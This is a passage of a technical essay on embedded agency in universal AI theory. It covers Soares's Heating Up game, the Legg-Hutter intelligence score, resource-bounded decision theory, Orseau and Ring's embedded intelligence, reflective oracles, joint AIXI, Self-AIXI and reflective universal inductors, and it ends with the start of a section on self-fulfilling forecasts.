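An agent faces a box that contains ten prizes. The box lets each agent take one prize through a simple action, P. A second action, X, cracks the box open and takes all ten, but requires the agent to reverse a hash. A hash function turns a string of bits into a scrambled string of fixed length. It is quick to compute, but with a good hash function nobody knows a much faster way to recover the original string than trying candidates one by one. To guard against X, the box has a thermometer, and it destroys itself and its prizes if the thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. An overheated agent gets 0 whatever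 it does, while a cool one gets 1 for P or 10 for X.

Soares gives no temperatures, but we can calculate some using the computer from the earlier thermometer example. It draws 20 W when idle and 120 W when working hard, and the thermometer shows 22 °C plus 0.05 °C for each watt of average draw. Suppose the box destroys itself above 25 °C, the reading at an average draw of 60 W, and the original string is a 40-bit password, with about 1.1 trillion candidates. At a billion candidates a second, trying them all takes 18 minutes at full power. An agent that searches for a fifth of the time and idles for the rest needs 92 minutes but draws only 40 W on average.

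| Agent | Action | Thermometer | Prizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes one prize without searching | P | 23 °C | 1 |
| Searches at full power | X | 28 °C | 0 |
| Searches a fifth of the time | X | 24 °C | 10 |
| Has the password stored | X | 23 °C | 10 |

The agent that searches at full power and the agent with the stored password enter the same password into the same kind of box, but the first gets nothing and the second gets ten prizes. The reward therefore can't be a function of the history and the action alone, because it would have to be both 0 and 10 for the same input.

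The difference in timing doesn't explain this. The agent with the stored password could wait 18 minutes before acting and still get ten prizes. Letting the agents see the thermometer doesn't help either, because the thermometer would then have to show both 28 °C and 23 °C after the same history. A random reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability would give both agents five prizes on average, which is wrong for each.

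### Scoring a function

A mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs. One program may multiply two numbers by long multiplication and another may look up the product in a table. They compute the same function, but they take different amounts of time and give off different amounts of heat.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a well-known score for agents in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their agent is a function π that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. An environment μ is a similar function, which returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and the score is

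Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

summed over all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. As in Solomonoff's theorem, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so simple environments count most. AIXI is the agent with the highest score.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave open how an agent produces its actions. It may be a computer program, an uncomputable function or a person pushing buttons. Leaving this open causes no problem in their own example, the Two Coins Game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time and earns 50 cents a round on average. A player who repeats a long calculation before every guess earns as much as one who remembers the answer, because the calculation doesn't affect the coins.

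In the Heating Up game the calculation does affect the reward, and Soares concludes that no combination of agent and environment in Hutter's framework captures the problem. His conclusion holds because the agent can arrive at the same action by a hot computation or a cool one. His wording is imprecise, because he writes that the heat depends on which action the agent chooses. If it depended on the action alone, an ordinary environment in which P gives a reward of 1 and X gives a reward of 0 would describe the game.

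Soares argues that scoring an agent in this game requires first locating it within the environment and then deciding what it "could have done". Suppose a deterministic program took P, and we ask what would have happened if it had chosen X. If we imagine changing only the program's output at the last moment, the password appears without a search and the agent gets ten prizes. If we instead imagine that the program carried out the search that would have led it to X, and that search ran at full power, the agent gets none. In Hutter's framework the question has only one answer, because each environment is defined as a function of the actions, and AIXI can run its models on every sequence of actions it considers. Soares points out that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals for an agent inside its environment.

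The Legg-Hutter score has another weakness, unrelated to heat, because K(μ) depends on the choice of universal computer. For Solomonoff induction, changing the computer alters the error bounds only by a constant. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and it calls the Legg-Hutter score entirely subjective. Even if everyone agreed on a universal computer, the score would still be the same for any two programs that compute the same function, including the two that get 0 and 10 prizes from the box.

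### Heat as one more regularity

Some specialists in AIXI think that such examples prove much less than their inventors suppose. AIXI considers every computable way in which observations and rewards could depend on the history and the agent's actions. If the agent's program and hardware never change, its history determines which computation it carries out, and the computation determines the heat. Write F for the true dependence of the reward on the history h, the action a and the program p. With p fixed,

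F(h, a, p) = f(h, a)

so the reward is a function of history and action after all. An agent that always reaches X by searching at full power can learn that X pays nothing, much as a child learns that a stove burns, without any theory of its own processor. The specialists apply the same argument to physical damage. If a fault makes a robot move its right arm whenever its program selects the left, this is just another computable environment, and the program can learn to live in it.

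This reply works when the game is repeated and the hardware stays the same. Suppose an agent starts 90% confident that X gives 10 prizes and 10% confident that it gives none. It expects 9 prizes from X and 1 from P, so it searches, overheats and gets 0. From then on it takes P. Over a thousand boxes it collects 999 prizes, only one fewer than an agent that took P from the start.

If there is only one box, the agent learns this too late. Defenders of AIXI can fairly answer that nobody should expect a learning agent to excel at a game it plays once. But the program that fitted a line to its own power draw could pass if it could also estimate how much power a search would need, because it could then predict that the search would overheat the box. An agent of Hutter's type might make the same prediction indirectly, if earlier tasks had shown it which kinds of action come with heat. Without such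 experience, it has no reason to expect that an action will fail because of the thinking that leads up to it.

Repetition doesn't help an agent that needs to compare different ways of computing the same action. Over a thousand boxes, searching a fifth of the time earns 10,000 prizes. The agent that has learned to avoid X earns 999, even though its forecast that X wins nothing is correct for the only way it ever computes X. It can't learn from its data that a slower search would win prizes, just as nobody could learn the processor's effect on the thermometer from readings taken at a constant 120 W. Its model also can't represent the alternative, because both searches end in the same action.

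An agent does worse if it carries out the same heavy calculation before every action. An agent that plans like AIXI, by evaluating every possible sequence of actions, probably does this. It overheats whichever action it chooses, including P, so it never gets a prize. It may learn, correctly, that no action gets it a prize, but this doesn't help, because it has to run the heavy calculation again before it can act on what it has learned. A far simpler program that always takes P would get one prize from every box.

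One defender of AIXI suggests fixing this by giving the agent a small inner program that chooses a larger program's computations and observes the results. Fast search, slow search and no search then become separate actions, so the reward is again a function of history and actions. This should work as long as the inner program gives off little heat, or always the same amount. The designer has to decide in advance which computations count as actions, and the Legg-Hutter score then applies only to the inner program.

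The same defender also finds it far-fetched that an agent would avoid a computation because of its heat. Heat is an unusual reason, but deadlines are common, and any decision with a deadline has the same structure. A correct answer is worth a lot before the deadline and nothing after it, and the answer alone doesn't show how long it took to compute.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Decision theorists have studied the cost of thinking in its own right. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, let the agent choose a program and make its payoff depend on both the program's output and its *complexity*. Complexity can mean running time, memory used or any other cost of running the program. If the world is in state s and the agent receives input t, program M produces the output O(M, s, t) at complexity C(M, s, t). The value of M is then

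Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

where Pr gives the agent's probabilities, u is the payoff, and the sum runs over all states and inputs.

In their main example, an agent must say whether a number below 2^40 is prime, or pass. A correct answer within 2^20 steps of computation is worth 10, and passing in time is worth 1. A correct answer after the deadline is worth 0, because lateness subtracts 10. The Heating Up game happens to have the same payoffs, with heat in place of running time. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) contrasts this approach with traditional game theory, in which computation does not reduce payoffs, so a rational player always works out whether the number is prime, however large it is.

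If the number is prime, the best program just prints "prime" and stops, but an agent that doesn't know the answer can't tell that this program is best. Halpern and colleagues handle this by giving the agent probabilities over how long each program will take and whether its answer will be right. The agent assigns probability to some mathematically impossible states, such as one in which 15 is prime, because it can't rule them out without doing the calculation.

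The stored password in the Heating Up game raises the same difficulty. For each of the 2^40 possible passwords, there is a program that stores it, and one of these programs takes all ten prizes without searching. An agent that picks one of them at random can expect about 9 × 10^(−12) prizes. If the agent thinks a slow search has a two-thirds chance of succeeding without overheating, it can expect about 6.7 prizes from the search, compared with 1 from P.

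The framework also puts a value on help with a calculation. Halpern and colleagues imagine a valuable secret in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits gives the agent no information about the secret, so the standard formula for the value of information gives zero. When computation reduces the agent's utility, the digits have positive value. In the Heating Up game, learning 20 bits of the password would leave about a million candidates, which the processor can try in a thousandth of a second. An agent that could otherwise search only at full power would gain nine prizes from the hint, because it would take X instead of P.

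A penalty for thinking also affects induction directly, because a reasoner that is penalized for each piece of evidence it processes will stop reading at some point. Suppose that an agent has to guess a hidden bit and can read signals that are each right 70% of the time. It gains 1 point for a correct guess and loses 0.03 points for each signal it processes. If the agent has to settle the number of signals in advance, three is the best choice. The majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, so the agent's average score is 0.694, compared with 0.670 for one signal and 0.687 for five. If a hundred signals are available, the last 97 have no influence on its guess. Halpern and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why first impressions matter so much. It can also explain why two people with slightly different starting opinions may reach opposite conclusions when given the same evidence.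 One becomes confident early and stops reading, while the other reads on and finds stronger evidence for the opposite view.

The framework leaves out the work of choosing the program. Halpern and colleagues allow a program's complexity to include how hard it is to find, but the comparison between programs still takes place outside the model, and the computation it requires isn't counted. If an agent in front of the box had to make that comparison on its own processor, the comparison could overheat the box too.

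### An agent that its environment computes

In 2012, Orseau and Ring took a more radical approach in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposing a measure of intelligence for agents that are computed by their environment rather than separate from it. They object that Legg's measure ignores time. A machine built to be AIXI would compute forever and never act. They build on Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, which looks for the best program on a given computer. The program gets a fixed time for each step, say a hundredth of a second, and if it produces no action in that time, a default action is taken. Bounded optimality accounts for deadlines, but its computer is still outside the environment, so the computer's heat could never reach a box of prizes.

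Orseau and Ring move the agent into the world in two stages. In the first, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, but an outside machine of unlimited power still runs the code. In the second, there is no outside machine. Programmers place a string of bits, π_1, into the world, and everything that happens to those bits afterwards follows from the workings of the world. Let π_2, π_3 and so on be what occupies the agent's place at later steps. The value of a history up to step t − 1 is

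V(π_1 … π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_(t−1)) [ γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t) ]

summed over all possible π_t. Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces π_t next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the π_1 with the highest value V(π_1) among all strings of at most l bits. Without this limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long. The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations, because both are just changes in the contents of the world.

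This definition can be applied to the Heating Up game. Let ρ describe the processor, the room and the box, and let the utility be the number of prizes taken, divided by ten. To score a program, one places it on the processor and works out what happens. Full-power search gets 0, P gets 0.1, and both slow search and the correct stored password get 1. If ρ instead spreads its probability evenly over boxes with different passwords, a program with one stored password almost always fails, and slow search scores highest. Soares's question about what the agent could have done becomes a question about what would have happened if the programmers had started with a different string of bits, which has a clear answer for every string as long as ρ covers them all.

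An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so it seems to need a calculation that includes itself. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids this self-reference by comparing finished programs. The best program may or may not reason about its own computing, depending on whether that helps in its environment. Orseau and Ring accept that only the programmers then make a genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. The definition therefore identifies the best program to build, but it doesn't give an agent already in front of the box a way to decide.

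They illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and the utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting square develops ways to avoid them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may blur or disappear. After the first few steps, π_t may be only a window onto the part of the world that the utility function evaluates.

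Critics have focused on ρ. Soares objects that the definition requires a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment, so it offers little guidance on how an agent should form such beliefs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant but similarly objects that it offers no way to compute ρ, because it assumes nothing about how the agent observes its environment. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggest starting from a universal distribution like Solomonoff's and biasing it with everything we know about the world.

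Orseau and Ring point out that if the environment can read an agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent therefore does well in every environment, and the ranking of agents depends on how much probability ρ assigns to environments like these.

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter raise a different objection in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They grant that the definition seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence. The formula allows almost any world, even one that doesn't run π_1 as a program, so ρ could describe a world in which the bits never do anything. Scoring the Heating Up game was possible only because ρ already contained the room's temperature, the rise of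 0.05 °C per watt and the 25 °C limit. An agent facing a real box would have to find out these figures, and the definition gives no method for that.

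## An inductor with no hypothesis that contains itself

An agent facing the prize box would do better with a model of the heat its own thinking gives off. It could perhaps learn such a model by induction if its hypothesis class included a world that contains the agent. Soares argues that a computable version of Solomonoff's predictor has no such hypothesis.

An inductor that considers only worlds whose programs are shorter than l bits and run for at most t steps between observations assigns probability zero to its own existence. To make a forecast, it has to run those programs, which takes more than t steps in total. A world that contains the inductor has to carry out all of the inductor's steps, so it also runs for more than t steps between observations and lies outside the hypothesis class.

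Soares's example is AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which runs every program of up to l bits for t steps per turn. There are about 2^l such programs, so AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps per turn and exceeds its own time limit by a factor of about 2^l, whatever the value of t. With l = 20 and t = 1,000,000, it takes about 10^12 steps, a million times the limit. Raising t to 10^13 would allow enough steps to run the old inductor, but the new one would need about 10^19. The length limit is less of an obstacle. The instruction to run every program of up to l bits for t steps is short, so for large l a program for a world containing the inductor might fit within l bits, though it would still be too slow.

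How much this matters depends on the data. If the inductor watches a lighthouse that flashes every tenth second, a tiny program that keeps printing a 1 and nine 0s predicts every flash. That program describes a world without the inductor, but this doesn't make its forecasts less accurate. Suppose instead that each new bit records whether the inductor's last forecast was above one half. To get this bit by simulation, a program would have to repeat the inductor's whole calculation, and no program in the class is allowed to run that long. The inductor might still find some easily computed regularity in its own forecasts. But against Putnam's device, which always outputs the bit that the inductor considered less likely, it would have a log loss of at least one bit per round.

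Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds it cannot compute. It would have to be uncertain about the result of a long calculation, as people are uncertain about the millionth digit of pi. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory theory of this *logical uncertainty*.

### Why unlimited computing power does not help

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI put no limit on how many steps a program can take. But no computer could carry out their calculations, and their hypothesis class contains only worlds that are easier to compute than AIXI.

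That class consists of the *lower semicomputable* environments. A number is lower semicomputable if some program can print an endless series of estimates that never fall and approach it from below. We need not know how close any estimate is. Suppose we want the probability that a certain program, fed with coin tosses, ever prints a 1. We can run the program on the possible sequences of tosses for more and more steps and add up the probabilities of those that have led to a 1. The total might be 0.25 after a thousand steps and 0.375 after a million. It never falls, but we may never be able to rule out another rise.

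Solomonoff's M is lower semicomputable for the same reason. Each time another program prints the history h, its weight is added to the sum. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, M therefore belongs to its own hypothesis class. M could learn to predict a source that produced bits at random with the probabilities in M.

AIXI's behaviour is harder to compute than M, because AIXI has to choose between actions. Suppose the estimates of expected reward so far are 0.52 for one action and 0.49 for another. Both may still rise, and there may be no finite calculation that settles which ends up higher. AIXI's choices are not lower semicomputable, so a world containing an AIXI agent is outside AIXI's hypothesis class. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists this among the theory's shortcomings, since AIXI cannot regard itself as part of its environment. It is also why critics imagine AIXI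 dropping an anvil on its own hardware.

Adding the missing agents to the class can be circular. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players do have each other in their hypothesis classes. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only opponents who cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect in every later round. The class also includes the opponent who has no fixed round and defects only after the other player does. Whatever weights a player gives to these opponents, the best reply is a policy of the same kind, so each player's policy is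 in the other's class.

If we add tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class. Adding that reply changes the other player's forecasts and therefore that player's best reply, which may also be missing. To avoid this, a class has to contain the best replies to itself from the start. Game theorists knew only small classes of this kind and had proved several impossibility results about larger ones. Finding a large class would be valuable, because Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players with a grain of truth learn to predict each other in a repeated game. Their play then approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

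The lack of a grain of truth does not prove that an agent's forecasts will be bad.

### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter looked for a proof in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only its *percepts*, the observation and reward it receives each turn. Wyeth and Hutter instead apply Solomonoff's mixture to the agent's whole history, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on, where each a is an action and each e a percept, so one distribution covers both actions and percepts. Their *joint AIXI* uses this distribution to predict the percepts that would follow each action, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

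Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. According to one, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and the percept repeats the action. According to the other, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.1 and the percept is the opposite of the action. The agent takes action 1. AIXI leaves the weights equal until the percept arrives, so it forecasts a percept of 1 with probability 0.5. Joint AIXI multiplies each weight by the probability of the action, which makes the normalized weights 0.9 and 0.1, so it forecasts a percept of 1 with probability 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent judges an action partly by what taking it would reveal about the world.

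In a very simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its percept is a reward equal to the action it has just taken. A person would notice this rule within a few rounds, and AIXI's predictor learns it too, whatever the agent does. If the copying rule has a weight of 2^(−10) in the mixture, the predictor loses at most 10 bits in total over all rounds.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the whole string of correct percepts tends to zero. They derive this from a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. For some of these sequences, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

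Most of the individual forecasts could still be good. Suppose the inductor gives the correct percept probability 1 on most rounds, but only 0.9 once in every thousand. After 100,000 rounds, the probability it has given to the whole string is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Each lapse adds only 0.15 bits to the loss, but the lapses never stop, so the total loss grows without limit.

In these lapses, the lost probability goes to programs that print the history so far and then run for ever without printing another bit. Because of such programs, Solomonoff's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. *Normalizing* a forecast means dividing both probabilities by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment of their class that keeps producing percepts, whatever the sequence of actions, the normalized version of the joint predictor gives the correct next percept a probability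 that tends to 1. The copying environment is deterministic, so the probability of the wrong percept must tend to 0 even on the sequence that defeats the original predictor. The shortfall must therefore come from programs that print nothing more. For example, a forecast of 0.899 for the correct percept and 0.001 for the wrong one leaves 0.1 unassigned, and normalizing raises the 0.899 to about 0.999.

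Normalizing may not help in environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think their result is unlikely to extend to such environments, though the question is open. They also mention a different mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses but reweights them only by how well they predicted the percepts. Its total loss on percepts is at most a constant more than that of AIXI's predictor, so a joint model can avoid the problem if actions don't change its weights.

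The negative theorem also does not establish whether joint AIXI would fail on actions it chose itself. Its choices are not drawn from the distribution it uses for prediction, so Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them. In the copying environment, an agent that wants reward should take action 1 every time, and the mixture would learn to predict this sequence because it is computable. The sequence in the theorem is uncomputable, so it must contain infinitely many 0s. The agent loses a reward with each 0, so joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence.

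Joint AIXI also models very little of itself. The sequence it predicts includes its actions, but not the time it takes to compute them or the heat this computation produces.

### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agent. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any given ordinary program ever stops. But it cannot do this for machines that use the halting oracle. That takes a stronger oracle, whose own users require a still stronger one, and so on without end.

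In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. A question consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p. If T outputs 1 on x with probability above p, the oracle must answer yes. If T always outputs something and the probability of a 1 is below p, the oracle must answer no. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

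Random answers let the oracle handle machines that contradict it. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, T always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, T always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, where random answers are allowed. No other probability of answering yes would work.

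This also stops Putnam's device from defeating the predictor, as long as the device has to read the forecast through the oracle. The predictor forecasts one half, and the device gets a random answer and outputs a random bit, so the forecast is correct. No machine in the class can reliably recognise a forecast of exactly one half and always output 0 in response, which would defeat the predictor. A machine can measure a forecast to any precision by asking the oracle about many values of p, but when p equals the forecast exactly, the oracle's answer may be random.

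The oracle also has some freedom with machines that may never output anything. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.7, but it can switch from yes to no at any point in between. If it switches at 0.6, we can treat T as a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Any other machine that queries the oracle about T gets the same probabilities.

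Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class that contains its own best agents. The class consists of every environment that a machine can compute with coin tosses and the oracle, with all missing probability filled in as for T. They then show that two things can be computed with the oracle:

- **The mixture.** A machine with the oracle can approximate the weighted average of all the environments from below, and the oracle fills in any missing probability. The result is another environment in the class.
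- **The choice of action.** Let V(A) and V(B) be the expected rewards of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. One builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If V(A) is 0.7 and V(B) is 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the answer is yes and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action will do.

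AIXI's choices fell outside its class because no machine in the class could reliably make this comparison. With the oracle, a world in the class can contain the agent's behaviour. *Reflective AIXI*, the agent that uses this class, therefore has a grain of truth even when its environment includes other agents as powerful as itself, and its forecasts of the consequences of its actual policy converge to the truth.

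No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is *limit computable*. A program can print guesses for each answer that approach the correct one, although the guesses may go up as well as down and nobody can tell when they are close. The program works through a list of all questions. At stage k it assigns rough answers to the first k questions, runs each machine they refer to for k steps, and checks for contradictions. If it finds no consistent way to extend its answers to the next question, it goes back and changes earlier ones. There are only finitely many possibilities at each stage, so the answers to the early questions eventually settle. One cannot build a halting oracle from the result, because the random answers leave out too much information. The original proof covered machines that output 0s and 1s, and *Limit-Computable Grains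 of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends it to larger sets of symbols.

AIXI is not limit computable, so Reflective AIXI is easier to compute, although it can model agents like itself and AIXI cannot. Wyeth and Hutter consider Reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But they think it is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

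A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee sensible actions. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ. The first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all by playing the opposite of the pattern. It never tries this because its prior makes it almost certain that any departure from heads will bring zero reward for ever. Its forecasts for always playing heads are accurate, but it never collects the data that would correct its forecasts for other actions. Leike and colleagues prove that agents avoid this failure if they use *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acting for a while as if it were true.

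Reflective AIXI can represent what other agents like it will do, but not the physical effects of its own computing. Its environments still determine the next percept from the history and the action alone, and this restriction kept the Heating Up game out of Hutter's framework.

To find out whether an ordinary program runs past some step limit, one could wrap it in another program that counts its steps and outputs 1 if the count passes the limit, then ask the oracle about the wrapper. But reflective AIXI does much of its own reasoning by consulting the oracle, and the theory assigns no duration or heat to a consultation, however hard the question. The agent therefore has nothing to learn about how much time its own thinking takes or how much heat it produces.

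### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced *Self-AIXI*, an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour. It has one mixture over environments and another, its self-model, over policies that might be its own. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get if it took that action now and afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXI has to search through all its possible future actions, while Self-AIXI searches only for a better next action. Since these better actions go into its history, the self-model can learn to predict further improvements.

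Suppose an agent can rest, which earns 2 points, or study, which earns 10 points if it sits an exam the next day and nothing otherwise. AIXI considers both days together and studies. Self-AIXI rests if its self-model gives only a 10% probability that it would sit the exam, because it then expects only 1 point from studying. Had it studied, it would have sat the exam, because that would then have been its best action. Self-AIXI will study if its self-model has learned from other situations that it usually takes the best action available. Otherwise it may keep resting and never collect the evidence that it would sit the exam after studying.

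Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One assumption is that Self-AIXI has a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its mixture over policies includes the policy it actually follows. They didn't construct such a mixture. Two groups did in 2025, using reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports both results.

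Another assumption is that taking an arbitrary action, instead of one its self-model recommends, doesn't make the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible reward much larger. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture by giving a computable environment and a universal computer for which Self-AIXI has a grain of truth but never converges to the best response.

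Self-AIXI's self-model predicts which action the agent will take, but not how long the agent will take to choose or how much heat it will give off. Because the agent's mixtures over policies and environments are separate and start out independent, learning about its own policy does not change its beliefs about its environment. If it learned that it was about to begin a long search, it would not change its forecast for a thermometer beside its processor.

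### One mixture over whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, proposes agents that drop this separation. Each hypothesis, called a *universe*, is a distribution over the complete sequence of an agent's actions and percepts, so it covers the agent and its surroundings together. As in joint AIXI, one mixture predicts both actions and percepts, and actions count as evidence. But the paper also gives the machines in its class access to an oracle, so that the class includes universes that contain such agents.

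A shared mixture lets an agent use what it knows about itself to predict others. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent gives equal weight to a universe where the other player is its copy and one where the other player decides by tossing a coin. If it cooperates, it expects 3 in the first universe and 1.5 in the second, or 2.25 on average. If it defects, it expects 1 and 3, or 2 on average. It therefore cooperates, although its choice has no causal effect on the other player. Decision theorists who count only causal effects would tell it to defect, since a defector gets more whatever the other player does.

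The preference for short programs encourages this kind of reasoning. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents of that length needs about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies of one agent might need only 1,020. Before any data arrive, the copies have about 2^980 times as much weight as any one pair of unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of Solomonoff's type always links agents to their environments in this way, whichever universal computer defines it, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

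Meulemans and colleagues use the reflective oracle and a new oracle that supports what they call a *reflective universal inductor*. The new oracle answers questions about whether the mixture itself gives the next bit b a probability above p after history h. The mixture averages over machines that can query this oracle, so the mixture and the oracle's answers depend on each other. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists for any lower semicomputable prior that gives every machine some weight, but they don't know whether that set is unique. As before, an answer may be random when the probability is exactly p.

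| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of a question | Any machine that uses the oracle | The shared mixture |
| Probability of runs that never produce a bit | Goes to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Stays out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Questions per output bit | No limit | The machine sets a maximum beforehand |
| Planning | Can look infinitely far ahead | Approximate, over a finite horizon that can grow |

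With either oracle, the agents have a grain of truth about universes that contain them, and their forecasts converge to the truth. *From AGI to ASI* credits this work with extending the theory of AIXI to embedded agents. Meulemans and colleagues are more reserved about their results. Their agents are uncomputable, and any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth. The agents must also all consult the same oracle, whose answers are fixed in advance so that their forecasts are consistent. Real reasoners have no shared oracle and would have to reach consistent forecasts some other way.

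Treating actions as evidence can also make the trap in matching pennies worse. An agent may believe that departing from its usual policy is a sign that it lives in a low-reward universe. It will then stick to its usual policy and never test the belief.

These agents come closer than Self-AIXI to representing the effects of their own computing, because their actions can be evidence about their surroundings. In the Heating Up game, suppose that, given that the agent takes X, 95% of the weight is on universes where it chose X by searching at full power, and 5% is on universes where it used a method that produced less heat. The agent then expects half a prize from X and one prize from P, so it takes P. It has accounted for the heat of its search, though its model represents that heat only through the lost prizes.

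But the agent still compares only actions, not ways of computing them. The limit on questions to the inductor's oracle doesn't account for the resources that computing uses either. Meulemans and colleagues introduced the limit for technical reasons, and a machine can still compute without limit between questions. To represent those resources directly, a hypothesis would have to describe which computations the physical world carries out. Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts from hypotheses of this kind.

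## Forecasts that change the outcome they forecast

A published forecast changes the world through its content, unlike a processor, which warms the thermometer beside it by the same amount whatever number its program outputs. If a newspaper gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning, some voters may want to join the likely winner, and if it gives her 30%, some of her supporters may stay at home. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if announcing it helps make it true, and *self-defeating* if announcing it helps make it false.

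In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani) and an article by Herbert Simon on election polls both argued that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own influence and still be right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a short history of the debate that followed Morgenstern's claim.

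### Accurate forecasts as fixed points

Let q be the chance of winning that a forecaster announces for a candidate, and let f(q) be her true chance after the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

f(q) = q

A number that satisfies this equation is a *fixed point* of f. Suppose f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, so that every ten points in the forecast add five points to her true chance. The only fixed point is 0.6. If the forecaster announces 0.3, her chance becomes 0.45. If he corrects the forecast to 0.45, her chance becomes 0.525, and after another correction it becomes 0.5625. Each correction halves the distance to 0.6.

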